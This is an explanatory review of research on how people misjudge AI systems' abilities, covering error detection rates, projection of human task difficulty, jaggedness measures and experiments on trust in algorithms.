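# How People Misjudge What AI Systems Can and Cannot Do

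## Two ways to misjudge an AI system: missing errors and drawing the wrong lesson from them

To decide how far to rely on an AI system, people need some idea of what it gets right and wrong. Few have test scores to go by. Most read some of the system's answers, spot occasional mistakes, and form a view of the system that they carry over to the next task. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists have studied how that view goes wrong. Here, "evaluator" means anyone who forms such a view, whether a paid rater, a doctor reading a draft report or someone asking a chatbot about a tax form.

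Judging an AI system is hard partly because current systems combine strengths and weaknesses that rarely go together in a person. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its flagship model of September 2026, reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, says in its post *FrontierMath Tier 4* that such problems can take experts weeks. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked sedans or why someone stops running after a bus. Astra got 53.6% right at its highest reasoning setting, while twenty people answering under the same conditions got 93.1%.

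Both scores come with caveats. The mathematics score comes from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in its original version. Reviewers kept only 522 of 3,466 draft picture questions, all of them ones where they agreed unanimously on the answer, so people were more or less bound to do well. The 40-point gap on these questions therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra misreads an ordinary photograph. Still, the same model did very well on mathematics problems that would defeat almost everyone and failed almost half of the picture questions, which almost everyone can answer.

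A better-known version of the contrast comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, which read 50.6% of the faces correctly, against 90.1% for people. The Decoder's news summary, *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), wrongly attributed both results to the same model. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7% on ClockBench, up from 13.3% for the best model when the test came out a year earlier, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026).

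### Noticing an error and inferring from it

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a photograph of a station clock at 10:23, and the chatbot answers 4:52 because it mistook the hour hand for the minute hand. To learn anything from that mistake, the person has to notice it and work out what it implies about the system's other answers.

Anyone who can read a clock can see at a glance when a model has misread one, and the mistakes are large. Stanford HAI gives a median error of one to three hours when models misread a clock, compared with three minutes for people. By contrast, only a few specialists could find a false step in a proof that answers a Tier 4 problem, and they might need days. So there is reason to expect that the errors people notice come disproportionately from tasks they find easy, though neither benchmark measured which errors people noticed.

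Drawing the right lesson from an error is harder than noticing it. When an AI system misreads a clock, the mistake is weak evidence about its other abilities. If an adult colleague misread a clock, it would be sensible to doubt their grasp of timetables and perhaps their eyesight. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on how researchers test language models, argues that this reasoning breaks down for AI, because a skill that often predicts similar skills in people often fails to predict them in AI systems. Jaggedness is the usual name for this mismatch with the human pattern, and human projection is the habit of assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for the machine.

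An AI system can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks almost identical. The Yale Review describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Stanford HAI describes a similar result from Fu and colleagues (2025), who trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar clock styles but not on real photographs or distorted dials. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may not fail in these particular ways, but a correct answer to one version of a question is still limited evidence that a model will answer the next version correctly.

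A person can make one of these mistakes without the other. An editor might catch every factual error in a chatbot's summaries and wrongly conclude that the chatbot is useless for programming. Another user might miss most of the errors but reason sensibly from the few he notices. It would help the editor to learn how well the chatbot programs, while the other user needs a way to check its answers.

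It also takes more evidence to show that someone drew the wrong lesson than to show that they missed an error. An answer key to the task is enough to reveal a missed error, but to identify a wrong lesson, a researcher must also know how the system performs on the task the lesson is about. For example, someone who sees a chatbot fail at clocks and stops trusting its mathematics is mistaken only if the chatbot is in fact good at mathematics.

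### The terms, with examples

*Human difficulty* is the share of people who get a task wrong. If 10 out of 100 people misread a clock face, the human difficulty of reading it is 10%. Human difficulty does not measure how hard the task feels or how much schooling it requires.

The *detection rate* is the share of a system's errors that an evaluator notices. An editor who marks six of the ten mistakes in a machine translation has a detection rate of 60%. The rate depends on both the evaluator and the kind of error. The same editor might find nine of ten grammatical mistakes but only one of ten wrong chemical names.

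*Calibration* is how closely someone's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. People often confuse the two. If a system is right 70% of the time, a user who puts 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so her confidence doesn't help her choose which answers to check. Another user, who puts 90% confidence in the right answers and 80% in the wrong ones, discriminates well, but his average confidence is 87%, which is 17 points too high.

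The human volunteers in Guo and colleagues' study provide a real example, though they were judging their own answers rather than a machine's. They got 85.7% of the 63 questions they were unsure about right, compared with 94.1% of the 459 they were sure about, so their confidence was only somewhat informative. Based on these percentages, they made about 36 errors, 27 of them on questions they were sure about.

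*Overreliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when a traveller follows a chatbot's mistaken visa advice. *Underreliance* means rejecting or not using the output when it is right, as when a pharmacist overrides a correct warning about two drugs. The same person can do both, so a survey that finds people trust AI "about the right amount" on average does not show whether they trust it at the right times.

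### How unequal detection distorts the picture

Leave aside for now the possibility that an evaluator marks a correct answer as wrong. The error rate she perceives is then the true error rate multiplied by her detection rate:

$$p = e \times d$$

Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong both inside and outside a reader's field. She catches 80% of the errors inside her field and 20% of those outside it, so she sees errors in 16% of the answers in her field and 4% of the others. The model therefore appears to make errors four times as often in her field, even though its error rate is the same outside it.

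If the model is instead better in her field, with true error rates of 10% inside it and 30% outside, she sees error rates of 8% and 6%. The model is three times as error-prone outside her field, yet it looks slightly more reliable there. All these figures are invented to show the mechanism.

| Case | True error rate | Detection rate | Errors she sees | Wrong answers among those she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
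| Equal reliability, inside her field | 20% | 80% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Equal reliability, outside it | 20% | 20% | 4% | 16.7% |
| Better inside, inside her field | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2.2% |
| Better inside, outside it | 30% | 20% | 6% | 25.5% |

The last column is the relevant one for overreliance. In the final row, the model gives 30 wrong answers in 100. She catches 6 of them and accepts the other 94 answers, 24 of which are wrong. The model looks better to her outside her field, yet about one in four of the answers she accepts there is wrong.

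She will rank the two fields in the wrong order whenever the ratio of her detection rates is larger than the ratio of the true error rates. She is four times as likely to catch an error in her own field, so the model would have to be more than four times as error-prone outside it before she saw more errors there. If the true error rate in her field is 10%, the rate outside would have to be above 40%.

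False alarms complicate this. Write $f$ for the share of correct answers that she wrongly marks as errors. The perceived rate becomes

$$p = e \times d + (1 - e) \times f$$

In the earlier case, the model errs on 20% of answers everywhere, and she misses a fifth of the errors in her own field. If she also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers there, she judges 20% of the answers to be wrong, 16% correctly and 4% mistakenly. Her estimate of the error rate is then exactly right. A person can therefore have an accurate overall impression of a model and still rely too much on some answers and too little on others.

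Outside her field, false alarms can mislead her more. The formula rearranges to $p = f + e(d - f)$, so the smaller the gap between $d$ and $f$, the less the perceived rate changes with the true rate. If she catches 20% of errors there and rejects 15% of correct answers, her perceived rate rises only from 15% when the model is always right to 20% when it is always wrong. If $d$ and $f$ are equal, her perceived rate depends only on how suspicious she is, not on how often the model is wrong.

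She could still reach the right conclusion if she knew her own detection and false-alarm rates, because she could then work out the true error rate. In the simple case with no false alarms, if she sees errors in 4% of answers and her detection rate is 20%, the true rate is 20%. She draws the wrong lesson when she misses some errors and assumes she saw them all. This is difficult to avoid in practice, because to learn her detection rate in a field she does not know, she needs an answer key or someone who knows the field.

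The formula also doesn't account for some errors in a field being easier to spot than others. After an update, a model may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so the detection rate falls along with the error rate.

### Two older ideas

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and moving around, are often harder for machines than tasks people find demanding, such as chess. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that perception and movement feel easy because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is a recent skill that people perform slowly and with effort.

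Some current evidence fits the paradox. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 25 models and traced 53% to perception, 41% to things the picture only implied, and about 5% to faulty logical reasoning. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. But the paradox is too rough to predict which easy task a given model will fail, and the list of such tasks keeps changing. Clock-reading scores, for example, rose within a year. The famous examples are also a biased sample, since tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, get little attention. The paradox is a claim about machines, and whether people expect or notice the pattern is a separate question.

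The second idea, "Gell-Mann amnesia", is about how people judge a source. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described a reader who finds many mistakes in a newspaper article on a subject he knows well, then turns the page and trusts the reporting on everything else. Crichton named the effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it, and admitted that he was using a famous name to make it sound more important. He described it in a speech at the International Leadership Forum in La Jolla, California, on 26 April 2002 (date and place from Geer, 2015).

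People now often apply the phrase to chatbots. It comes from an anecdote about newspapers that Crichton told in a speech about the worthlessness of media predictions, and he offered no measurements. The arithmetic above also explains much of the same behaviour without forgetting, because a reader who cannot see the errors in the foreign news sees little there to distrust. Crichton's additional claim is that the reader has seen the errors in coverage of his own field and fails to apply the lesson elsewhere. Testing this would require showing people the errors in one field and then measuring whether their trust in another field changes.

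It is also unclear whether such errors should change the reader's trust by much. Crichton assumed that a newspaper that is bad on physics is also bad on foreign affairs. An AI system's abilities can be uneven, so the same assumption could lead a physicist to dismiss a model that is weak in her specialty but excellent at translation.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers use formal models, such as the very simple detection formula, to work out what an evaluator should conclude given a certain detection rate or a certain belief about how abilities go together. They use controlled experiments to test whether real people behave that way. In these experiments, they plant errors of a known kind, or vary only the wording of an answer, and record what people notice, believe and accept. Random assignment lets them attribute a difference to the thing they varied, but volunteers with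 little at stake may check less carefully than a radiologist or a lawyer would.

Field studies of those professionals at work can show how often they rely on AI too much or too little when errors have consequences. But causes are harder to isolate in the field, and it is sometimes harder to establish which answers were right. Surveys reach far more people and show what they believe about AI and how they say they use it, but a survey without an answer key cannot show whether those beliefs are accurate. Recorded cases, such as court filings with invented citations, prove that a failure happens and often show how the people responsible missed it. They cannot show how often it happens, because nobody has counted the filings where someone caught the error or where it went unnoticed.

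Most of this evidence comes from studies of people using a particular model, and the results about the model may go out of date sooner than the results about people. An error rate from 2023 describes a system that few people still use. A finding that people accept a confident wrong answer more readily than a hesitant one may well hold for newer systems, but the study would have to be repeated with them to be sure.

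## Theories of why human judgement of AI is uneven

An evaluator who notices an error still has to decide how much it should lower her opinion of the system. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) give a formal account of this decision in *Human Learning about AI*. They propose that people judge a machine much as they would a person, which works badly when the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for the machine.

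### What one failure suggests about ability

Their account begins with an "ability model" of how people judge each other. In this model, each person has a single level of ability in a field such as school mathematics, and each problem has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Good performers rarely fail easy problems, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability. Solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, because poor performers rarely manage it. This is a sensible way to judge schoolchildren, since the statistical models that examiners use to score standardised tests have the same properties.

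To put numbers on it, suppose a system is either strong or weak, with even odds before any evidence. A strong system succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak system on 70% and 20%. Write $p_s$ and $p_w$ for the strong and weak systems' chances of success on the task in question. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the system is strong, once it has failed:

$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{1-p_s}{(1-p_s)+(1-p_w)}$$

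If a system fails an easy task, the chance that it is strong is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or 14%. If it fails a hard task, the chance is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80), or 33%. If how hard a task is for people made no difference to the system, so that a strong system succeeded on 80% of both kinds of task and a weak one on 50%, the chance would be 29% after either failure.

| Result observed | Chance it is strong, if human difficulty matters | Chance it is strong, if it does not |
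|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 14% | 29% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 29% |
| Success on an easy task | 58% | 62% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 62% |

(Anyone checking the paper's algebra will find that its formal condition on failures has the inequality the other way round. This appears to be a slip, since it contradicts both the paper's own prediction and the test-scoring models it cites.)

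The second part of the account is projection: people let human difficulty stand in for the machine's own. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as a weighted average:

$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

Here $\delta_H$ is the human difficulty of the task, $\delta_A$ is its difficulty for the AI system, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. If 10% of people fail a task and the system fails it 40% of the time, someone with $\lambda = 0.5$ treats the task as having a 25% failure rate, and someone who projects fully treats it as having a 10% failure rate.

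Projection can make people trust a system too much as well as too little. An evaluator might believe the first column of the table when the second is true. After seeing the system fail an easy task, she expects it to succeed on 74% of further easy tasks and 26% of hard ones, but the correct expectation is 59% for both. Her opinion of the system has fallen too far, yet she still trusts it too much on easy tasks because she thinks even a weak system gets most of them right. After seeing it succeed on a hard task, she expects 89% on easy tasks instead of the correct 68%.

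People can project features other than difficulty. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for train times to Leeds, and it gives either the times to Leicester or a recipe for leek soup. Both answers are useless, but a person who gave the recipe would seem much less competent, so someone who projects will think worse of the chatbot for giving it. People also project onto other people. Dreyfuss and Raux note that a native speaker may take a foreigner's basic grammar mistakes as a sign of poor education, because the same mistakes would suggest one in another native speaker.

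People who assume that a system has a single level of ability in a field can also be misled, even if they know exactly which tasks are hard for it. The assumption implies that if one system is better than another at one task in the field, it is at least as good at all the others. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that this may be false, for instance when different systems excel at different kinds of task.

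### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux show that these mistakes can persist even after a firm has used a system for a long time. In their model, a manager has two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard, and can give either kind to people or to an AI system. She knows how well people do, but she sees how well the AI does only on the tasks she gives it. This is an example of selective feedback, which means learning whether a system was right only in the cases where one used it or checked it.

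They then look for an equilibrium, meaning a choice and a belief that sustain each other. Her choice must be the best one given what she believes about the AI's ability, and her belief must fit the results of that choice at least as well as any other belief her model of the world allows. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Unlike the more familiar Nash equilibrium, it allows for people whose model of the world is wrong.

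If the manager projects fully, using AI for only one of the two kinds of task is never an equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that people succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while the AI succeeds on 70% of both. (These figures are invented, and the calculations use a simple test-scoring model in which the log odds of success equal ability minus difficulty.) If the two kinds are equally common, the best policy is to use AI only for the hard tasks, which gives an overall success rate of 80%.

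A manager who starts with this policy, giving AI only the hard tasks, sees it succeed on 70% of them, far more than people do. On a single scale of ability, anyone that good at hard tasks should succeed on about 98% of easy ones, so she gives it those too. Overall success falls to 70%. The level of ability that best fits her results from both kinds of task implies success on about 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones. Both rates are higher than people's, so she keeps using AI for everything.

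If the AI succeeded on only 55% of each kind of task, she would make the opposite mistake. As before, she would try it on hard tasks, be impressed and extend it to easy ones. But the AI's average would now be 55% against people's 60%, so the ability that best fits its results would be below the human level. She would therefore stop using the AI altogether, even for the hard tasks, where it does 25 points better than people. She would then see no more results that could change her mind, which is why no adoption is a possible equilibrium in the model however good the AI is.

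In the same example, suppose the AI succeeds equally often on both kinds of task, and its success rate rises over time. It becomes worth using on hard tasks at 30% and on easy ones at 90%. The manager who projects cannot settle on using it at all until the rate reaches 60%, at which point she can settle only on using it for everything. She therefore adopts it too late and then uses it too widely. Dreyfuss and Raux find the same pattern when they let the technology improve in their model.

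These results assume that the manager never questions her assumptions. In the first example, she believes the AI succeeds on 95% of easy tasks when it succeeds on only 70%. If she kept a separate tally for easy tasks, she would notice the error within a few dozen tasks. So the equilibrium probably describes people who rely on a general impression of a system better than it describes firms that record results by type of task. The proof also assumes full projection. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that presenting an AI as more human-like increases projection and so makes all-or-nothing adoption more common, and they tested this prediction in an experiment.

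### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, assume much less about how people reason. They start from the fact that users decide which questions to give a model. An ordinary benchmark uses a fixed set of questions, so a model's score is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x, f(x))$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of the test made up of question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if model $f$ answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. When people choose the questions, performance becomes

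$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of $x$ among the questions people delegate to that particular model. A model can therefore do badly in use either because it is weak or because people give it the wrong questions.

People choose which questions to give an AI system based on what they have inferred from its earlier answers. Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind these inferences the human generalization function. It describes how a person who has seen a system answer one question revises their belief that it will answer another correctly. For example, someone who sees a model solve a university physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

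In the main example, one model answers all arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. A second model also answers all arithmetic questions correctly, and it can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is better because it can do everything the first can and more. But users work out that the first model can only do arithmetic, so they give it only arithmetic questions. When they see the second model do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, they conclude that it can do all mathematics and also give it single-variable calculus questions, which it gets wrong.

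With 100 questions of each type, the first model gets 100% of its delegated questions right. The second model gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%. On a benchmark of all 300 questions, the first model would score 33% and the second 67%.

The second model's users still receive twice as many correct answers. Whether they are worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and a question the user keeps earns nothing. The first model then earns 100 points and the second $200 - 100c$, so the weaker model is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That could easily be true of drug doses, but probably not of ideas for a birthday present.

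Vafa and colleagues also prove that this kind of reversal is possible for any two models where one gets right every question the other gets right, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. The reversal would happen if people sent the better model mostly questions it fails and the worse one only questions it can answer. The proof doesn't show that people actually choose this way, so Vafa and colleagues then collected data on the inferences people make.

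The two theories are fairly compatible. Dreyfuss and Raux propose a specific rule for how people generalize, based on ability and difficulty within one field. Vafa and colleagues do not specify a rule, and they allow for people who draw no conclusions from one field about another. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that their model can also allow for this, if people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics but not in literature.

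### Measuring how far a model departs from the human pattern

Projection would do no harm if the same tasks were hard for people and for machines. How much harm it can do depends on how jagged the system is, and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on that. Their starting point is how far a model's score on each task lies from the human average, measured in human standard deviations:

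$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of people's scores. They cap $z_i$ at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values across $N$ tasks, where $\bar z$ is their mean:

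$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

A model that beats people by the same margin at everything scores 0, and so does a model that is equally bad at everything.

The Google DeepMind researchers illustrate the index with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, where people averaged 6.24, and 41% on the puzzles, where people averaged 64.2%. Its scores were 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, for an index of 0.91. In this example, Gemini became less jagged because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics.

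We can learn very little about a model's overall jaggedness from two tasks, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two $z$ values, so swapping one test for another could change it greatly. The human baselines also differ. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME baseline as expert, but not the one for the puzzles. If a comparison with ordinary adults instead raised the mathematics value to the cap of 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0.

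A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of about 0.47, because a perfect score is 2.5 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.6 above it on the puzzles. So some of the apparent jaggedness comes from how widely people's scores vary, and a value like 0.91 is hard to interpret without many more tasks.

The index uses one average score per task, so adding more tasks would still miss some of what matters for projection. A model could score higher than people on a mathematics test overall and still fail the questions that almost everyone gets right. The ChatGPT version that Dreyfuss and Raux tested came close to this, scoring higher than people on average but lower on the easiest problems.

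Morris and colleagues also distinguish the jaggedness that benchmarks measure from the jaggedness users perceive. They expect the two to differ partly because some users write better prompts than others, and they suggest showing users a model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. The two may also differ because users notice errors more easily in some tasks than in others, which can make an evenly reliable model look uneven.

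### What a test made for people shows about a machine

Jaggedness is defined by comparison with people. The comparison becomes more problematic when researchers also use it to decide whether a system has an ability at all. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) identify five human-centred assumptions in research on language models, including the use of benchmarks originally made for humans. They also point out that people with advanced technical expertise automatically attribute human traits to machines, just as others do.

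In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines often treat a difference in performance as a difference in competence, even though people and machines may face different constraints. For example, an image classifier might have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person looking at the same meaningless pattern can say that it shows nothing. He recommended making comparisons fairer by giving both sides the same limits or adapting the task to each.

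Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply a similar argument to language models. They describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, the use of human ways of succeeding and failing as the standard for judging whether a system has an ability. *Auxiliary oversight* is overlooking that something other than a lack of ability caused a poor result. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is refusing to credit a system with an ability because it succeeds by a different method from people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can fail a test despite having the ability, just as critics often warn that it can pass without having it, so neither result is conclusive.

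ChatGPT famously miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A child who made this mistake would probably be unable to count or spell. But language models usually receive text in chunks of several letters, not letter by letter, so this may have happened because the model had little information about individual letters. In that case, the mistake is a reason to expect trouble with anagrams and rhymes, but not with accounting.

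This kind of defence can excuse too much, because someone can always suggest a hidden obstacle after a model fails. It becomes convincing when researchers remove the obstacle, for example by separating the letters of the word, and the model then succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to check whether an auxiliary factor is affecting its performance, but warn that researchers may find a pattern in the network that plays no significant part in what it does. If the obstacle is present whenever a user gives the model a certain task, she is right not to rely on it for that task, whatever its underlying competence. Her distrust is mistaken only if she extends it to tasks where the obstacle is absent.

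Mancoridis and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that success can mislead in a similar way. The title refers to the façades that supposedly made poor Russian villages look prosperous. An exam can test understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways. A pupil who adds the tops and bottoms of fractions separately will say that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and a few well-chosen sums will reveal this and other common misconceptions. Someone who gets them all right almost certainly understands fractions.

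Sums chosen to test pupils can't establish that a system understands fractions if it can misunderstand them in a way no pupil would. It could pass every one of those sums and fail the next. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it when filling a gap in a poem. A person who can explain the scheme can normally supply the rhyme, but GPT-4o's explanation was poor evidence that it could do so.

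Millière and Rathkopf would want to know whether some auxiliary factor stopped GPT-4o from using an understanding it had. The answer matters to anyone studying what models understand, but less to someone deciding whether to let one write verse, because either way a good explanation of rhyme did not predict good rhyming. The two arguments are compatible, since the first is a reason not to read too much into a failure and the second is a reason not to read too much into a success. Both are reasons to check a system on the task itself instead of inferring its ability from a related task, as we can with people.

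Researchers can make the same mistake when they use language models in place of human volunteers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a common practice of checking that a model responds as people do in one experiment and then assuming that it will do so in related ones. They cite a study in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. (The two figures may come from different models.) A researcher who checked only well-established effects would miss the second problem. If a model finds an effect about as often when people show none, its results are almost no evidence of how people would respond.

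### Why experience with people is a poor guide

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) tries to explain why abilities that go together in people don't reliably go together in AI systems. People carrying out a task also monitor their progress, notice when something has gone wrong and change their approach. These processes shape what people do but leave few traces in the text and images used to train AI. According to the paper, models therefore learn to reproduce much of people's output without acquiring some of the processes behind it. Because these processes are nearly always present in people, we expect them in AI systems too, and so we badly misjudge how a system's performance on one task will carry over to another.

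As an illustration, Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, ten times each, to build a web app for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but most failures came from positions that broke the rules of chess. A beginner programmer might struggle with the code but would check that the puzzles worked, so someone who judged the apps by their code would expect valid puzzles. Newer models have replaced all three, and Mineault and colleagues expected this particular fault to disappear.

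Mineault and colleagues make the point more general by analysing longer tasks. They use data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose a model and a group of people each complete half of one-hour tasks. On the curves that Mineault and colleagues fit, the people would complete about 20% of ten-hour tasks and the model about 4%. On six-minute tasks, the model would complete about 87% and the people about 74%. An evaluator who saw the model's results on one-hour tasks and assumed that its success rate varied with task length as people's does would therefore expect too much of it on long tasks and too little on short ones. These numbers are rough because the human curve rests on just two figures from one set of tasks.

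The rest of the explanation is more speculative. Mineault and colleagues show that the abilities they have in mind are rare in the benchmarks that leading AI companies report, though they relied on GPT-5.2 to classify the benchmarks. They have not shown that missing training data causes the failures, and they did not measure what users expect. But the explanation does suggest why projection might persist as models improve. Each new model's output may look more like a person's, so people may make stronger assumptions about how the model produced it.

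### Bias or reasonable default

It is tempting to call projection a bias and leave it there. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that it can also result from a lack of information. In their account, a person has a vague impression of how hard a task is for the AI and combines it with a first guess based on how hard it is for people. The vaguer the impression, the more weight the guess should get. In the textbook version of this calculation, with normally distributed errors,

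$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{impression}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{impression}} + \sigma^2_{\text{guess}}}$$

where the two variances measure how unreliable the impression and the guess are. If the impression has three times the variance of the guess, $\lambda$ is 0.75. On this view, a newcomer to AI projects heavily for much the same reason that a doctor relies on average recovery times when she knows little about the patient.

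This defence works only if a task's difficulty for people is a reasonable first guess at its difficulty for the system. Suppose a system fails 20% of tasks on average, people fail 30%, and we want to predict how the system will do on a task that 70% of people fail. If the two failure rates are unrelated, the best guess is still 20%. If the system's failure rate typically rises by half a point for every point rise in the human failure rate, the best guess is 40%. If it rises by a full point, the best guess is 60%. How far someone should project human difficulty onto a system therefore depends on the system and the field, and hardly any users know the right figure.

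The evidence from Dreyfuss and Raux doesn't settle whether people generally project human difficulty onto AI too much. Their participants' confidence in ChatGPT fell by about a third of a point for each point of human difficulty, on a set of mathematics problems where its accuracy was not reliably related to human difficulty. The participants had no way of knowing that human difficulty was a poor guide to those problems. If it predicts failure reasonably well across most of the tasks people give AI systems, relying on it could serve them well on average.

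Judging an AI system by what is hard for people seems a reasonable default for someone who has never used one, because they have little else to go on. It seems to be a bias when it survives a clear record of results, as when someone has watched a system fail dozens of easy tasks and still expects it to do well on the next one. Many users fall somewhere in between, because they have a great deal of experience but see the results of only some of the answers they use.

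### Differences an evaluator cannot see

Dreyfuss and Raux assume that the manager always learns whether a task she delegated succeeded. Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical preprint with no experiments, examines what an evaluator can establish when her perception is limited. Mahran partitions everything an evaluator might be shown into groups whose members look identical to her. Her verdict can depend only on what she perceives, so she must give the same verdict on everything in a group.

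A manager who reads no Finnish might have to review two Finnish translations of a contract, one correct and one missing a "not". If she can't tell them apart, she will either approve both or reject both. She also can't discover the problem by examining her own impressions, because both versions seem the same to her. This is an extreme example of how hard it is to learn one's own detection rate without an answer key.

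Mahran also shows that passing a test establishes only a minimum for what a system can distinguish. A system that passes everything an evaluator can grade must draw at least the distinctions she draws, but she can't tell whether it draws many more. A pass from an evaluator who is too undiscerning for the task looks the same as a pass from a competent one. The minimum also covers only the ability to tell things apart, not to do anything useful with them. For example, a program that repeats its input treats every input differently but has no other skill.

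The central claim is hard to dispute logically, because it follows almost immediately from the definitions. It is less clear how much it limits evaluators in practice. The manager could compare the two versions side by side and see that one is a word shorter, or run both through another translation program. Mahran's theory accounts for this by treating the pair as something new to perceive and the tools as part of the evaluator. The limit therefore applies to an evaluator with a fixed set of tools, and people can often get better tools.

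Evaluators can also ask someone else. A Finnish speaker would spot the missing "not" and a lawyer might spot a misused legal term, so together they can tell apart versions that neither could alone. By Mahran's reasoning, a second evaluator helps only if she sees a difference the first misses, so two lawyers with the same training and no Finnish may be little better than one. Mahran cites a supporting study of AI systems used as judges, in which a judge gave a model higher scores when the model's mistakes resembled its own.

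The theory's least realistic assumption is that two things are either distinguishable or not. Most evaluators catch some errors of a given kind and miss others. The reader in the earlier example, who was judging answers outside her field, catches 20% of errors and wrongly rejects 15% of correct answers. She would reject 15.5% of answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and 17% from a model that is wrong 40% of the time. Her verdicts contain some information about which model is better, but she would need to judge about 9,500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

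## Experiments on what people conclude from one success or failure

Most experiments on how people learn from a machine's performance tell participants whether each answer was right, so that errors don't go undetected. Participants might then generalize from that result to more of the same task, to easier or harder tasks, to other topics, or even to other machines.

### More of the same task

The best-known experiments predate chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as university admissions officers and predict how well real MBA students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model predicted the same students' performance from the same data. In a practice round of 15 students, a quarter of the participants saw how close the model's predictions came, a quarter made their own predictions and saw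 how close those came, and a quarter did both. The remaining quarter skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

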